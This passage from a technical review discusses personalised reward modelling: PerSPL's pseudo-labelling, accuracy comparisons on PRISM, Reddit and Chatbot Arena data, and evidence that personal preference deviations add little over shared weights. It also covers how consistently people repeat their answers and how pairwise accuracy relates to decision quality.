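
*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds responses that nobody has judged to its training data. To make scores for different prompts comparable, the method first pushes the average score in each judged pair towards zero. For example, scores of 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another, both become 0.5 and −0.5. It then estimates which scores the person's preferred responses usually get, labels unjudged responses as good or bad where it can do so with high confidence, and trains again on the enlarged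 dataset. The added labels are guesses based on the existing answers, so they can repeat the model's mistakes.

The table compares each method with a model that treats everyone alike. All the test answers came from real people, and the percentages show how many of their choices the model predicted.

| Source | Data | Answers from each person | Same model for everyone | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
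| Cai and colleagues | PRISM | About 3 conversations | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| Cai and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 50 pairs | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| Cai and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 100 pairs | 67.8% | 68.7% |
| Cai and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 150 pairs | 68.1% | 69.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 100 pairs | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 150 pairs | 64.4% | 70.9% |
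| Xu and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 12 pairs | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 25 pairs | 80.3% | 83.0% |

The figures for Cai and colleagues are for the version that uses the same response features as the shared model. A version with newer features scored up to one point higher, but not because it learned more about each person.

Most of PerSPL's 7.5-point gain on Reddit summaries comes from comparing it with a weak shared model. The same kind of model scored 67.8 per cent in the other study. Differences in the data probably don't explain this, since an off-the-shelf reward model scored almost the same in both studies (64.4 and 64.5 per cent). With 100 pairs per person, PerSPL scored only 0.7 points higher than Meta Reward Modeling, which Xu and colleagues also ran. Going from 100 to 150 pairs made little difference to either method.

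Accuracy measured with simulated users depends heavily on how researchers construct those users, so it is a poor guide to accuracy with real people. PerSPL predicted 95.7 per cent of choices in one dataset, where both the users and the responses were artificial, but 71.6 per cent in another, where simulated users judged responses that people had rated.

A model that is accurate on average can also predict some people's preferences badly. In Cai and colleagues' test on PRISM, accuracy averaged about 38 per cent for the tenth of people with the lowest scores, which is worse than guessing. Part of that shortfall is due to chance. If the model were 65 per cent accurate for everyone and each person had 15 test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 43 per cent.

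### Good predictions without a personal utility

A model can predict someone's choices without learning anything about that person, as in the earlier example where one flat was better in every way. In data from many people, good predictions may come entirely from tastes that nearly everyone shares.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) separate these shared tastes from personal ones. They represent each person's weights as a shared part plus a personal deviation and fit both together. They then set all the deviations to zero, which should make the model's predictions worse if it has learned something useful about individuals.

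Community Alignment is a dataset of people's choices between chatbot responses. For 200 people in the dataset, with a median of 225 pairs each, the model correctly predicted about 67 per cent of new choices, 3 percentage points more than the pretrained reward model it started from. Removing the personal deviations changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The deviations didn't help even among people with at least 250 pairs.

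The researchers also fitted new deviations from the shared weights for 60 people the model hadn't seen, using 5, 10, 25 or 50 pairs from each. Adding these deviations never gave better results than the shared weights alone, and with five pairs the results were 1.2 points worse because the deviations fitted noise. The researchers then predicted each person's choices using weights fitted to someone else, which did about as well as the person's own weights on both Community Alignment and PRISM.

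The method may have missed real personal preferences, so the researchers tested it on 60 artificial users with very different tastes. On one split of these data, shared weights predicted 52 per cent of choices and personal weights 91 per cent. The researchers also planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The method can therefore find strong personal preferences when they are a weighted sum of the features. It might still miss weaker preferences, or ones that the features don't represent.

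These results do not fit well with the small gains that Cai and colleagues and Xu and colleagues report. The methods and data differ, but software errors may also matter when gains are this small. Eldagla and colleagues say, citing private correspondence, that a preprocessing bug affected the published accuracies of LoRe, an earlier personalised method. In their replication, LoRe predicted 99.5 per cent of the choices it was trained on but only 61 per cent of new ones. For now, there is good evidence that pooled answers can predict an individual's choices moderately well, but only weak evidence that a few dozen answers show how that individual differs from everyone else.

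### How often people repeat their answers

No model can predict every answer if people would answer the same question differently on another day. Suppose someone gives their more usual answer to a question with probability p. The best possible prediction is then right with probability p, and two separate answers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose a person answers each question twice, independently, and each time has a 0.8 probability of choosing the option they favour. Their two answers agree 68 per cent of the time, and no model can be expected to predict more than 80 per cent of their answers. If people repeat 90 per cent of their answers, the best possible model could predict about 95 per cent of them if all questions were equally difficult, but only 90 per cent if people were certain about most questions and chose between the two options at random on the rest.

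Researchers have to ask the same people the same questions twice to find this ceiling. The ten test questions in the heart-transplant study were new, so we can't tell how much of the 20 per cent error came from the participants and how much from the fitted utilities, though the results give some clues.

Accuracy was 82.3 per cent for the 13 people who wrote explanations, which implies about 69 per cent for the other 13. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that people who wrote explanations may have been more engaged and consistent. The gap is about twice its standard error, so it could also be partly due to chance.

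The size of the predicted gaps in utility is another clue. About two thirds of the wrong predictions, ignoring "too close to call", were for pairs with a predicted gap of less than 0.1, where we would expect people to waver. But about 6 per cent of answers contradicted a predicted gap of 0.1 or more. The method was meant to get the weights within 0.05 of the true ones. If it had, and people had answered consistently with a weighted sum, all its wrong predictions would have been for gaps of 0.07 or less, given the kind of outcomes it uses. So some participants must have made real mistakes, changed their minds or had preferences that a weighted sum can't represent.

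Simulated users avoid most of this problem. Shen and colleagues showed each pair to the simulated user in both orders and kept only the answers that stayed the same. A person's answers would include many of the doubtful cases this filter removes. UserAlign treats people's answers as free of mistakes. Pădurean and colleagues defend this by arguing that people usually have clear and stable preferences during a short task. That is plausible for choosing dinner, but people answering a questionnaire about heart transplants have to form opinions on trade-offs they may never have considered.

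### From pairwise accuracy to good decisions

Knowing how many choices a model predicts correctly isn't enough to know how good its decisions will be, but in the umbrella example we can calculate how the two are related. Suppose we offer someone either the middle outcome or a lottery with chance q of the best one, with q drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and they answer without mistakes. If our estimate of u is off by e, we predict the wrong choice whenever q falls between the estimate and the true value, which happens on a fraction e of questions. If we use the estimate to choose for them on every question, the average loss in utility is e²/2.

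A model that predicts 80 per cent of pairwise choices correctly therefore loses only 0.02 in utility on average, because most of its mistakes are on close decisions. At 90 per cent, the average loss is 0.005. Pairwise accuracy is a useful guide here.

That result depends on the model facing the same mix of choices in use as in the test. The reward model in the earlier best-of-n example, which wrongly put worthless answers in its top 5 per cent, would get about 90 per cent of random pairs right, but its average true reward with 64 answers was only 0.04. A reward model with normally distributed random errors that gets only 70 per cent of pairs right would average about 0.85, because its mistakes rarely put a terrible answer first.

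Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy scores don't directly measure the quality of a personalised chatbot's responses. Shen and colleagues compared the final responses and found that steadier estimates of the weights didn't always produce better responses. Their method's weights varied less across different samples of up to 100 answers than those from a plain maximum-likelihood fit. But after 100 answers, the simulated users preferred the plain fit's responses in 72 per cent of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 55 per cent for captions and 57 per cent for stories. One possible reason is that the best mixture of models need not have the same weights as the user's preferences. For example, a user who cares equally about brevity and accuracy might be happiest with a mixture weighted towards the accuracy specialist if that specialist already writes briefly.

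A developer who knows what the utilities are for is therefore safer testing the decision itself, as Pădurean and colleagues did by asking people to compare the chosen response with the default. The win rate of 85.8 per cent after ten questions is direct evidence that people usually preferred the chosen response, but it doesn't show by how much.
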